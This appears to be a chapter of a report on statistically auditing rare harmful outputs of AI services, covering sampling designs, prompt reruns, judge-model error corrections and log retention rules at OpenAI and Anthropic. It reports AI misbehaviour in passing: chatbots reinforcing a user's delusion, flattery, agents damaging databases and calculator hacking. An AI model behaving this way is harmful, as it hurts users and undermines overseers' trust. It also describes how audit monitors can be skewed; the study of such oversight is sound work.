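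In the other 5% of audits, a harmful record does turn up and counts for 19,900 conversations, which raises the estimate from 0.9 to 2.9 in 10,000. The estimates are correct on average, but almost every audit reports a figure slightly too low, and a few report one about three times too high.

The low estimates matter little here only because the classifier catches 90% of the harm. An auditor can't take that figure from the developer's test set, which contains harms that someone already knew how to look for. Suppose the service also produces 5,000 conversations a month in which it gradually reinforces a user's delusion, and the classifier, built to detect weapons and malware, flags none of them. The true rate would then be 1.5 in 10,000, but the auditor would have a 74% chance of finding no harm in the 5,000 unflagged conversations it labels, and would then report a rate of about 0.9 in 10,000.

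For harms the classifier does not recognize, the stratified design is equivalent to a simple random sample of size 5,000. The classifier reduces the labeling needed only for harms it recognizes, and this reduction tempts auditors to label too little of the stratum that contains the unrecognized harms.

Worsening user mood is a signal that can help auditors discover new kinds of harm, but it is nearly useless for estimating their rate. OpenAI has AI judges look for past conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and then ask whether ChatGPT did something to cause it. It found such conversations roughly twice as likely to contain problems. If one group of conversations is twice as likely to be harmful as the rest, even the best split of labels between the two reduces the number of labels needed by at most about 3%, whatever the size of the group. The classifier in the worked case reduces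 it much more because a flagged conversation is about 1,800 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one.

### A keyword search is not a sample

Searching the log for suspicious words may find harmful records quickly, but records without any of those words have no chance of being selected. Weighting cannot correct for this, because a record's weight is 1 divided by its selection probability, which is zero for these records. The search can still show that harm occurred. If the auditor also knows the size of the whole frame, labeling a random sample of the results gives a lower limit on the rate, but no upper limit.

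Litigants disputed this difference in a copyright case. News organizations sought 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* describes as a random sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI offered in October 2025 to run search terms across the sample and hand over only the conversations that implicated the plaintiffs' works. OpenAI argued that this would better protect users' privacy.

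The magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, reasoning that a complete analysis also needed the logs that seemed irrelevant. A district judge affirmed the order in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI was contesting sanctions that could bar it from relying on the sample.

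The seemingly irrelevant logs are needed to estimate a rate because they supply the denominator. If the plaintiffs found 200 conversations that reproduced their articles in a random sample of 20 million, they could estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000. OpenAI's privacy objection is still serious, because the full sample exposes millions of conversations unrelated to newspapers.

Keywords do no damage to an estimate if the auditor uses them to form a stratum and samples the remaining records too.

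### Pinterest's daily sample

The image-sharing platform Pinterest has run a design of this kind every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates the share of views that go to posts, known as Pins, that break a given policy. Instead of sorting Pins into a few strata, the system gives each one its own chance of selection. A Pin j with Cⱼ views that day and a risk score sⱼ from the company's safety models gets the weight

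wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε),

and the chance that any one draw picks it is pⱼ = wⱼ ÷ (sum of all weights). The exponent ν controls how strongly the draw favors widely seen Pins, and γ how strongly it favors risky ones. The small constant ε keeps every Pin's chance above zero, however low its score. Pins without a score receive a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content stays in the frame.

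A language model that can read images labels each sampled Pin, with Yⱼ = 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and people check some of its labels. The system then divides each Pin's contribution by its selection chance:

θ̂ = (sum of CⱼYⱼ ÷ pⱼ over the draws) ÷ (sum of Cⱼ ÷ pⱼ over the draws).

This is the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1, so the views cancel and each draw counts in proportion to 1 ÷ (sⱼ + ε). A Pin with a score of 0.8 was about four times as likely to enter the sample, relative to its views, as one with a score of 0.2, so it counts about a quarter as much. The risk score affects only which Pins the model labels and how much each label counts.

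In three policy areas, this weighting raised the share of violations among labeled Pins to 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times its level under sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy area's rate. Because one sample covers the whole platform, the company can break the estimate down by country or by the age of the content without drawing a new sample.

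Those ratios overstate the gain in precision, since the extra violations carry smaller weights in the estimate. The researchers also simulated a population of 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations. Weighting the sampling by score raised the share of violations in a sample of 10,000 from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%. By the square-root rule, narrowing it that much without score weighting would take about 3.4 times as many labels. When they raised γ to 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few low-scoring items with enormous weights dominated the estimate.

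To detect this, Dobi and colleagues track the effective sample size, (sum of aᵢ)² ÷ (sum of aᵢ²), where aᵢ is the weight of draw i in the estimate. The effective sample size equals the number of draws if all weights are equal, but at γ = 4 it fell to about 1% of that. An auditor should ask for this figure whenever a developer reports that a sampling design has found hundreds of harmful outputs.

When the risk score in the simulation was badly degraded, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval widened by 63%. This behavior is useful to an auditor, who can see the loss of precision in the wider interval.

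Pinterest keeps its absolute rates confidential, and the researchers all work there, so outsiders can check the mathematics and the simulation but not the rates. In principle, the design is fairly easy to adapt to an AI service. A private conversation has no audience to weight by, so the auditor can set every Cⱼ to 1 and rely on the score alone. But a harm with a rate of 1 in 10,000 is fifty times as rare as the simulated violations. A harm that the safety models don't recognize would also still get a low score, and so a small chance of selection and a very large weight if selected.

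### Many records from one user or agent

The binomial formula assumes that each draw is independent of the others. Records from the same user usually aren't, because someone who once gets a harmful answer may well go back and ask for more. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if records from one user are no more alike than records from different users, and 1 if they are all the same. When an auditor takes m records from each user, the variance grows by the design effect

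D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and n records carry about as much information as n ÷ D independent ones.

Suppose an auditor picks 200,000 of a hypothetical service's 20 million users at random and reads all their conversations, about a million in total. If 10,000 users had one harmful conversation each, the sample will include about 100 of them, and the interval around the estimated rate will be about plus or minus 20%. If instead 1,000 users had ten each, the sample will include about 10 of them. The auditor still expects to read 100 harmful conversations, but the interval widens to about plus or minus 62%. Sampling a million conversations individually at random would give about 20% in both cases.

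Agent runs cluster too, since a company may give its agent the same job thousands of times. Khurdi ran nine models on 20 tasks, eight to 32 times each, and recorded whether each run damaged the database. The intraclass correlation between runs of the same model on the same task was 0.124 in one group of models and 0.212 in another. With 16 runs of each task, the higher value gives a design effect, D, of about 4.2, so the 16 runs provide less information than four independent ones. Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage frequent, so the correlation in ordinary traffic could be quite different.

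The rule of three has the same weakness. Ten thousand runs without a harmful output, all from one customer, provide considerable evidence about that customer's jobs but very little about other customers' jobs.

Records from the same account tend to be correlated, so an auditor can draw records individually across all accounts. If the harm builds up over weeks and the auditor must read whole histories, the auditor can instead treat the account as the unit when computing the confidence interval. Tool calls within a run are even more closely correlated, so an auditor who labels 50,000 calls from 200 runs has much closer to 200 independent observations than to 50,000.

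### Rerunning logged prompts

A log holds one reply to each prompt, but models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt could have produced a different reply. One harmless reply is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is safe. In Khurdi's main set of 13 model-task pairs that produced damage, a single run caused no damage 80% of the time on average. The most capable model tested did damage in 5 of 32 runs on one task. At that rate, an auditor would need about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing damage at least once.

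If the model is still available, an auditor can send it a logged prompt many times and count the harmful replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* did this with 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark instead of logged prompts. Five small open models each answered every request 10,000 times, and another model judged the answers. Llama-3.1-8B's single most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 attempts. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

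This brute-force method is expensive, and it runs into the same arithmetic as reading the log. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, those 10,000 attempts yield one harmful answer on average. Importance sampling reduces the number of attempts by drawing answers from a different model that misbehaves more often and then weighting them. If p(x) is the original model's probability of producing answer x, q(x) is the altered model's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

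(1 ÷ k) × (sum of h(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x) over the k answers).

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered one once in 10. In 500 attempts, the altered model produces about 50 harmful answers. If each is 1,000 times as probable under the altered model as under the original, it gets a weight of 0.001, and the estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. This is the same correction used for the flagged conversations, applied to answers instead of records.

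It is hard to find an altered model that misbehaves in the same way as the original. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then added the average difference to its activity as it wrote, at an adjustable strength. To keep the altered model close to the original, they could blend the two models' word probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few words. If the added difference is too strong, the altered model produces many harmful answers that the original would almost never write, and these get almost no weight in the estimate.

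With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000. Overall, the method matched brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in reply to innocent but leading questions, and its advantage there was larger for rarer behaviors.

The comparison is convincing for probabilities of about 1 in 1,000 but weaker for smaller ones, because the brute-force figures become unreliable. The researchers excluded from the comparison any request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. They also report some individual probabilities as small as 5 in a trillion, which nobody could confirm by brute force.

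### From single prompts to a whole service

To estimate the rate for a service, an auditor would draw m prompts at random from the log, estimate for each one the probability Q of a harmful reply, and average the results. Reruns of one prompt form a cluster, however, so their value depends on how much Q varies between prompts:

variance of the average = Var(Q) ÷ m + (average of Q(1 − Q)) ÷ (m × k),

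where k is the number of plain reruns per prompt. More reruns shrink only the second term.

If every prompt on a hypothetical service has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply, running 10,000 prompts 100 times each is as informative as sampling a million independent conversations, and the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 20% of the estimated rate. If instead 1 prompt in 10,000 always gets a harmful reply and the rest never do, an auditor who samples 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of drawing none of the bad ones, and rerunning the sample will not reveal them.

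Real services are probably closer to the second case. In the rewording experiment in *Estimating Tail Risks*, Qwen2.5-7B's chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from 1 in 5,000 with the original wording to 45% with the worst rewording. When differences are that large, testing more prompts is a better use of a fixed budget than rerunning each prompt more times.

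The study found that estimates of Q are useful for more than calculating an average. If F(t) is the share of prompts whose Q is at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a Q above t is 1 − F(t)ⁿ. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted this chance well for the other 70%. The study split the requests at random, though, so this result is weak evidence about a service whose users change what they ask.

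### What reruns miss

Most outsiders can't use the importance-sampling method because altering a model's internal activity requires access to its weights. The developer would have to run the procedure or give the auditor that access. For plain reruns, an auditor only needs to be able to send prompts, but the reruns should go through the same safeguards as real traffic, as they did in Sheahan and Carroll's study.

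Reruns also have to recreate the circumstances of the original conversation. Williams and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own deployment again and comparing the results with what it had done the first time. They concluded that if the rerun environment had matched deployment perfectly, their largest forecasting error would have been about 2.5-fold, instead of the twentyfold error on calculator hacking. They suspect that most of the mismatch came from a difference between their test software and the live system, which they say they have since fixed.

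Tools are a harder problem because an agent's next step depends on files and databases that have changed since the original run, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm under study. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. At first, a model that compared real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. The improved simulation required access to OpenAI's internal records, so an outside auditor could hardly repeat it without the company's help.

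Public prompts are a poor replacement for deployment logs here. In Sheahan and Carroll's study, forecasting errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehavior most relevant to agents as for the other kinds.

Rerunning only the last reply also misses any harm that develops after the user responds, such as when a chatbot's first bad suggestion leads the user to ask for something worse. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in preliminary attempts to simulate several turns, but that result may depend as much on the misbehavior they were counting as on how much later turns matter.

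Logged prompts also go out of date. Misbehavior rates often varied more within the deployment of one GPT-5 model than between successive models, so prompts from one month may poorly predict the rates in another. For failures too rare to appear in a sample of practical size, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the prompts likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the oversampling, as in a stratified sample of records. They add that even this would fail if a new model had an ability that no earlier prompts called on.

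## Labelling errors and how to correct for them

After drawing a sample, an auditor has to decide which records are harmful. When harm is rare, a labeler who is right 99.9% of the time can still produce an estimated rate about ten times too high.

### From a record to a label

Labeling starts with a rubric, a written definition of harm with rules for borderline cases. Human reviewers can apply it, as can a judge model, an AI model that labels records as harmful or not. Pinterest uses both, according to Dobi and colleagues. Policy experts label a "gold set" of posts, and the company treats their labels as the truth. A language model then reads each sampled post with a description of the policy and returns a label, a short reason and its confidence. Pinterest launches a new metric only if the model does well enough on the gold set and its measurements come close to those from majority votes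 of three human reviewers. After launch, people relabel a random part of each day's sample. If a rate jumps, the company reruns the labeling on the same posts and sends the violations that most affect the estimate to experts for a final decision (adjudication).

Pinterest also compared its labelers with expert decisions in two policy areas, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that are violations with the share of violations that the labeler flags. A majority vote of three human reviewers scored about 3 points higher than a single reviewer, while a majority vote of three models scored 1.8 points lower than the single reviewer in one area and 0.6 points lower in the other. Single models varied more. In one area, one model caught 8.2 percentage points more of the violations than the single reviewer, and another caught 7.5 points fewer. An auditor who changes labelers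 between two months could easily mistake the resulting difference for a trend.

An automated judge's labels need to be compared with human labels, even when several copies of the judge vote. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used three differently prompted versions of the same judge to sort model outputs by how they handled a request. One person then rated 105 outputs without AI help. The final automated label matched 35 of the 38 outputs the person classed as compliance, but only 5 of the 27 classed as "safe help". One rater can't settle which labels were right, but this much disagreement about "safe help" shows that an auditor should examine that category more closely.

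### Why false alarms decide the result

A labeler can make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly harmful records that the labeler marks as harmful, and specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless records that the labeler marks as harmless. The false-alarm rate is 1 − Sp. If p is the true harmful-output rate, the labeler marks as harmful a share

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

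Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity labels the invented service's conversations, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Then

q = 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999 = 0.00109, or about 11 in 10,000.

Over the month's 100 million conversations, the judge flags 9,000 harmful ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. Perfect sensitivity would change the reported rate by only 0.1 in 10,000, but specificity changes it enormously:

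| Specificity | Rate the judge reports, per 10,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 101 | 0.9% |
| 99.9% | 10.9 | 8% |
| 99.99% | 1.9 | 47% |
| 99.999% | 1.0 | 90% |

For this reason, Pinterest writes its judge's prompts to minimize false alarms, as long as the judge still catches enough violations. Dobi and colleagues add that the judge's false alarms are mostly borderline posts and rarely innocent ones, so an inflated rate still partly reflects what users see, although it overstates the rate of violations under the written policy.

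Human reviewers also raise false alarms, and a reviewer who wrongly marks 1 record in 1,000 as harmful would inflate the rate just as much. If three reviewers made such mistakes independently, at least two would wrongly mark the same record only about 3 times in a million. But their mistakes on borderline records are probably not independent, because the same ambiguous wording misleads all three.

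### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the auditor knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, solving the equation for p recovers the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p̂ = (q̂ + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1).

For the invented service, this gives (0.00109 − 0.001) ÷ 0.899, or 1 in 10,000.

In practice, the auditor has to measure specificity. Suppose people have confirmed that 10,000 records are clean, and the judge raises 10 false alarms on them. The estimated false-alarm rate of 10 in 10,000 matches the true rate, but its 95% interval runs from 4.8 to 18.4 in 10,000. At the low end, the corrected harmful-output rate is (10.9 − 4.8) ÷ 0.9, or almost 7 in 10,000. At the high end, the false-alarm rate exceeds the 10.9 in 10,000 that the judge flagged, so the corrected rate is negative and the auditor has to report zero. The range from zero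 to almost 7 in 10,000 comes from the uncertainty in specificity alone, so it would be just as wide if the judge had labeled every conversation on the service.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes every source of sampling error. For harmful records, it is

Var(p̂) ≈ [q(1 − q) ÷ n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²,

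where n is the number of records that only the judge labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of clean and harmful records used to test the judge. The p² makes errors in sensitivity nearly irrelevant for rare harms, while errors in specificity count almost in full. To estimate the invented service's rate to within 20%, the auditor would have to test the judge on about 12 million clean records. People reading a simple random sample would need to label only 960,000.

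Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. To meet it when the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a judge with 90% sensitivity would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.7 in 10,000. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two replies, met the condition there, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

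Having people read everything the judge flags is usually much less work. In a random sample of a million conversations, the judge would flag about 1,090, and people would find 90 of them harmful. This removes the false alarms, provided the people are accurate. The auditor still has to read some of the unflagged conversations to estimate how many harmful ones the judge missed (about 10 in this sample), as in any stratified sample.

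### Using old error rates for a new model

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimate stays valid even if the share of harmful records differs between the test set and the service. An auditor can therefore measure a judge's sensitivity on a set deliberately rich in harmful records. The estimate does require the judge to miss harmful records and flag harmless ones at the same rates on the test records as on the service's records, so it is risky to measure sensitivity and specificity once and use them for years.

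Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when that requirement fails, measuring judge quality by Youden's J (Se + Sp − 1). On a set of biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 but 0.38 for those by Qwen 2.5. In one biology comparison, using shared error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better. For the invented service, suppose specificity falls from 99.9% to 99.8% when the developer releases a new model, perhaps because its replies discuss danger more openly. An auditor who corrects with the old figure would report a rate of about 12 in 10,000, although the true rate is still 1 in 10,000.

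Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model, with an interval, before trusting any corrected estimate. This is good advice, but a high J doesn't make the corrected rate reliable when harms are rare. The hypothetical judge has a J of 0.899, higher than any Fiedler measured in math or biology, yet its corrected rate is still nearly useless after its false-alarm rate is measured on 10,000 clean records. An auditor of rare harms should also publish the false-alarm rate and the number of clean records used to measure it.

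### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a large set of machine labels with a small set of human labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method. In the paper's demonstrations, confidence intervals that treated machine predictions as correct missed the true value every time.

Suppose a judge labels a random sample of U records, and people and the judge both label a separate random sample of L records. Let g be the judge's label and h the human one, each 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. In the form given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is

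p̂ = λ × (average of g over the U records) + (average of h − λg over the L records),

where λ sets how much the machine labels count. With λ = 1, the auditor takes the judge's rate and adds the average difference between people and judge. Suppose the judge labels 10 million conversations on the invented service and reports 10.9 in 10,000. In a further 100,000, people find 10 harmful conversations and the judge flags 109. The average difference is (10 − 109) ÷ 100,000, or −9.9 in 10,000, so the estimate is 1 in 10,000.

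The estimate is unbiased because both samples are random samples of the same log, so the judge's average label differs between them only by chance. The estimate adds λ times this average and then subtracts it, which leaves the average human label. This works for any judge, however inaccurate, and for any λ fixed in advance. It fails if the human labels are wrong, or if the human-labeled records come from a different month or product.

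A bad judge makes the estimate less precise. With λ = 1, the variance in this example is about ten times that of the human labels alone, because the judge's false alarms in the smaller sample add noise. A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ to minimize the variance, which here gives about 0.08, so the machine labels hardly count. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) offers a rule of thumb for the gain. The number of human labels needed falls by roughly the squared correlation between human and machine labels, which is

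ρ² = (Se + Sp − 1)² × p(1 − p) ÷ (q(1 − q)).

For the invented service, ρ² is about 0.07, so the auditor needs about 890,000 human labels instead of 960,000. The same judge would save 88% of the labels if one conversation in ten were harmful. If one in 10,000 were harmful, the judge would need a specificity of 99.99% to save even 43%.

The human-labelled sample can also be too small to contain any harmful conversations, as often happens with a random sample of 10,000 from the service. The usual formula then sets λ to zero, and the auditor gets an estimate of zero with a zero-width interval, although under the rule of three the rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which combines machine predictions with an adaptive choice of records for people to label, reports a related failure. On one dataset of rare events, its intervals contained the true value far less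 often than they should have.

### Setting limits on how bad the judge can be

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), a study from University College London and Google DeepMind, estimates the harmful-output rate (p), the judge's sensitivity (Se) and its false-alarm rate (1 − Sp) together, by finding the combination that makes the observed labels most probable. A record with both a human and a judge label falls into one of four groups, with probabilities p × Se, p × (1 − Se), (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) and (1 − p) × Sp. A record with only a judge label is positive with probability q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp). The new step is to confine sensitivity and the false-alarm rate to ranges calculated from the human-labeled records, so that a small, unlucky sample can't push them to implausible values.

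The method assumes that the human labels are correct, that both sets of records come from the same population, and that the judge's error rates are the same for all records. A second version relaxes the last assumption by grouping records by the judge's confidence and making a separate estimate for each group.

Both versions were tested on existing human-labeled data. The task on Jigsaw, a collection of toxic comments, was to estimate how often a small model misclassified a comment. The task on SafeRLHF was to estimate how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. The basic version had up to about 9% lower mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) than PPI++ and similar methods. The grouped version reduced the error by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and 30% on SafeRLHF compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels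 were scarce. A standard method would need about 1.4 times as many human labels to match a 30% reduction.

These gains probably don't carry over to harms as rare as 1 in 10,000. In a simulation with a true rate of 1% and a judge with 99% sensitivity and specificity, the basic version's estimates averaged 1.8% to 2.1%, depending on the number of human labels (25, 50 or 100). Shen and colleagues warn that the data only weakly determine the estimate when the human sample contains few records of the rarer kind. They also show that a wrong limit on the false-alarm rate biases the estimate most when failures are rare, and that more data does not remove this bias if the limit stays fixed.

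### When reviewers disagree about harm

All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but people often disagree about what is harmful. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, defined as

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Simple percentage agreement can mislead when harm is rare. If 0.01% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who marks everything harmless would agree with the truth on 99.99% of them and have a kappa of 0.

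Recent studies report fairly good agreement on clear cases and less on hard ones. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked people and an automated judge whether model responses showed particular violations, and *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared people and judges on a five-point severity scale. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a judge labelled the same prompts and responses. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) chose prompts that a strong safety classifier had misclassified. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared people with a judge across harm categories and South Asian languages, and *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared automated judges with each other.

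| Study | Labelers compared | Sample | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Two people | 90 responses | 0.76 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | A person and a judge | 90 responses | 0.71 |
| *Chain of Risk* | A person and a judge, final responses | 80 examples | 0.74 |
| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* | Two people and a judge | 1,050 pairs | 0.72 |
| *Paved with True Intents* | Two people, borderline cases | 225 prompts | 0.55 |
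| *IndicSafe* | A person and a judge, by harm category | 5% of the data | 0.56 to 0.71 |
| *RAG-Safety-Bench* | Two automated judges | Whole benchmark | 0.47 to 0.66 |

A judge may agree with people about as well as people agree with each other and still be too inaccurate to count rare harms. If a judge raised no false alarms on 80 clean records, its false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%, which would put the reported rate near 400 in 10,000 even if harmful outputs were rare.

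The choice of reviewer can also change the rate. All three labelers agreed on 90% of the 1,050 pairs, yet one person marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103, so the first person's rate would be 56% higher. A critic could fairly object that a "true rate" based on one reviewer's labels is just that reviewer's opinion.

The best approach is to define a harmful record as one that a fixed procedure marks as harmful, such as a majority vote of three trained reviewers, with an expert deciding contested cases. Lee and colleagues assume a settled protocol like this. The auditor can then publish each reviewer's harmful-output rate next to the final one. In *Paved with True Intents*, most disagreements were between neighboring grades of harm, so publishing a rate for every grade would also make many of them visible. A more detailed rubric may also reduce disagreement. In *Improving Labeling Consistency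 with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three models with the same detailed definition agreed unanimously more often than three people did in all three categories of harm, though models can also agree on a mistake.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* found that different judges gave different absolute rates but generally showed the same trends when averaged over many samples. A developer that promises to keep its harmful-output rate below 1 in 10,000 should therefore specify the labelling procedure as part of the promise.

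### When the judge is the developer's own model

Developers often use their own models as judges. In Sharma and colleagues' study of disempowerment, for example, Claude models graded conversations with Claude. A model may be lenient toward outputs like its own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had too little data to tell whether judges favor their own answers. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) and *Metric Match* (2026) later reviewed the evidence and listed such favoritism among judges' known biases. Model families can also be harsher or more lenient overall, as *StereoTales* (2026) found when it compared ratings from 23 models with human ones.

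For an audit, blind spots that the judge shares with the audited model may matter more than favoritism. If a developer's training leads its models to treat flattering a deluded user as good service, a judge from the same family may not flag it. Suppose the judge catches only 45% of the invented service's harmful conversations, but the developer claims it catches 90%. The Rogan–Gladen correction with the claimed figure would give a rate of 0.5 in 10,000, half the true rate.

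The developer's best defense is that the judge's origin doesn't matter if the auditor's own reviewers label a random sample from the same log. Prediction-powered inference then gives an unbiased estimate even if the judge is heavily biased, and the judge's bias only widens the interval. This holds only if the auditor fixes the judge's version before drawing the sample and hides the judge's labels from the reviewers. Otherwise the developer could tune the judge to the sampled records, or the reviewers could defer to its labels. Even under these conditions, the auditor needs nearly as many human labels for rare harms as it would without a judge.

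Replacing the judge with a rival company's model is cheaper, but that model makes errors of its own. A reasonable compromise is to run judges from two developers and have people read every record that either flags. This should catch more of the harm that one judge misses, although both could still miss the same conversation.

### When new harms appear

A judge's sensitivity depends on which harms are in the traffic. Suppose the 5,000 delusion-reinforcing conversations a month that the classifier missed are a new kind of harm, and a judge tuned on last year's harms misses them too. The judge now catches 9,000 of 15,000 harmful conversations, so its sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%. A correction that uses the old sensitivity still gives a rate of 1.0 in 10,000, when the true rate is 1.5 in 10,000.

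Defenders of judge models can answer that a judge is easy to update. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* points out that a model rereads the current definition with every conversation, while retraining human reviewers after every revision is too expensive. Pinterest also refreshes its gold sets and checks its judge against people every day.

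Updating the definition only helps after someone has noticed the new harm. Reviewers would have to read about 60,000 random records to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of those 5,000 conversations, and they would have to recognize a harm that the rubric doesn't mention. User complaints, news reports and outside researchers will often reveal it sooner. The auditor can then add the harm to the rubric and relabel earlier months whose records still exist to find out when it began. Pinterest similarly relabels past samples periodically when its policies change.

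## How long records are kept and who decides

An auditor can relabel past conversations only if someone has kept them. The developer sets a default retention period, but users can delete their chats, and business customers can sign contracts under which the developer stores nothing. A court can override all of these decisions.

### Retention rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

The table gives the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic had published by autumn 2026. It draws partly on OpenAI's *Temporary chat FAQ* and, for business and API customers, on Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*

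| Type of record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Temporary or incognito chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days (business plans) |
| API prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days in abuse monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| Records flagged for abuse | Longer than 30 days if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years |
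| De-identified copies | Exempt from the 30-day deletion | Up to 5 years if the user allows training |
| Zero data retention | No text, with exceptions | No text, with exceptions |

OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of most API traffic for up to 30 days, so an auditor can't count on having the full month. It keeps none for audio transcription and translation. In the versions of ChatGPT for large companies and universities, the customer's administrators choose how long chats are kept.

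Keeping flagged records longer than others can badly distort a late audit. Suppose the invented service followed Anthropic's API rules, and an auditor opened January's records in December. The 99.5 million unflagged conversations would be gone, but the 500,000 flagged ones, 9,000 of them harmful, would remain. The harmful rate among the remaining conversations would be 1.8%, or 180 times the true rate. If the developer had recorded January's total of 100 million conversations, the auditor could still report that at least 0.9 in 10,000 were harmful.

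Anthropic also keeps data for five years when a user submits feedback on it, for example by pressing the thumbs-up button. Rated conversations are therefore among the easiest to compare across years, but people who rate chats may not be typical users.

### Exceptions to zero data retention

OpenAI keeps some records even for customers with zero data retention. It scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any that its classifier flags, whatever the contract. Several API features, including the one for running agents, can also keep working data. OpenAI can withdraw a model's zero-retention option from a particular customer, with written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep text that its classifiers flag and allow its staff to read that text.

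Anthropic makes exceptions to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it retains its safety classifiers' results even when it doesn't store the text. An auditor could count flags from those results but could not check whether any flag was correct without the text.

### Changes in 2026 for the most capable models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring customers who previously had zero retention to accept 30-day retention when using its most capable models, the Mythos class. The rule applied on every platform that offers the models, but text from customers who use them through Amazon's or Google's cloud stays in that cloud. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to pose real risks to its business, but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests, according to a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic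 requires data logs* (2026).

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026), OpenAI instead promised to keep offering zero data retention and previewed a system named Private Safety Processing. In this system, automated software looks for patterns across a customer's interactions, which are kept either in storage the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's staff see an alert's category and severity but none of the text, unless the customer chooses to share it.

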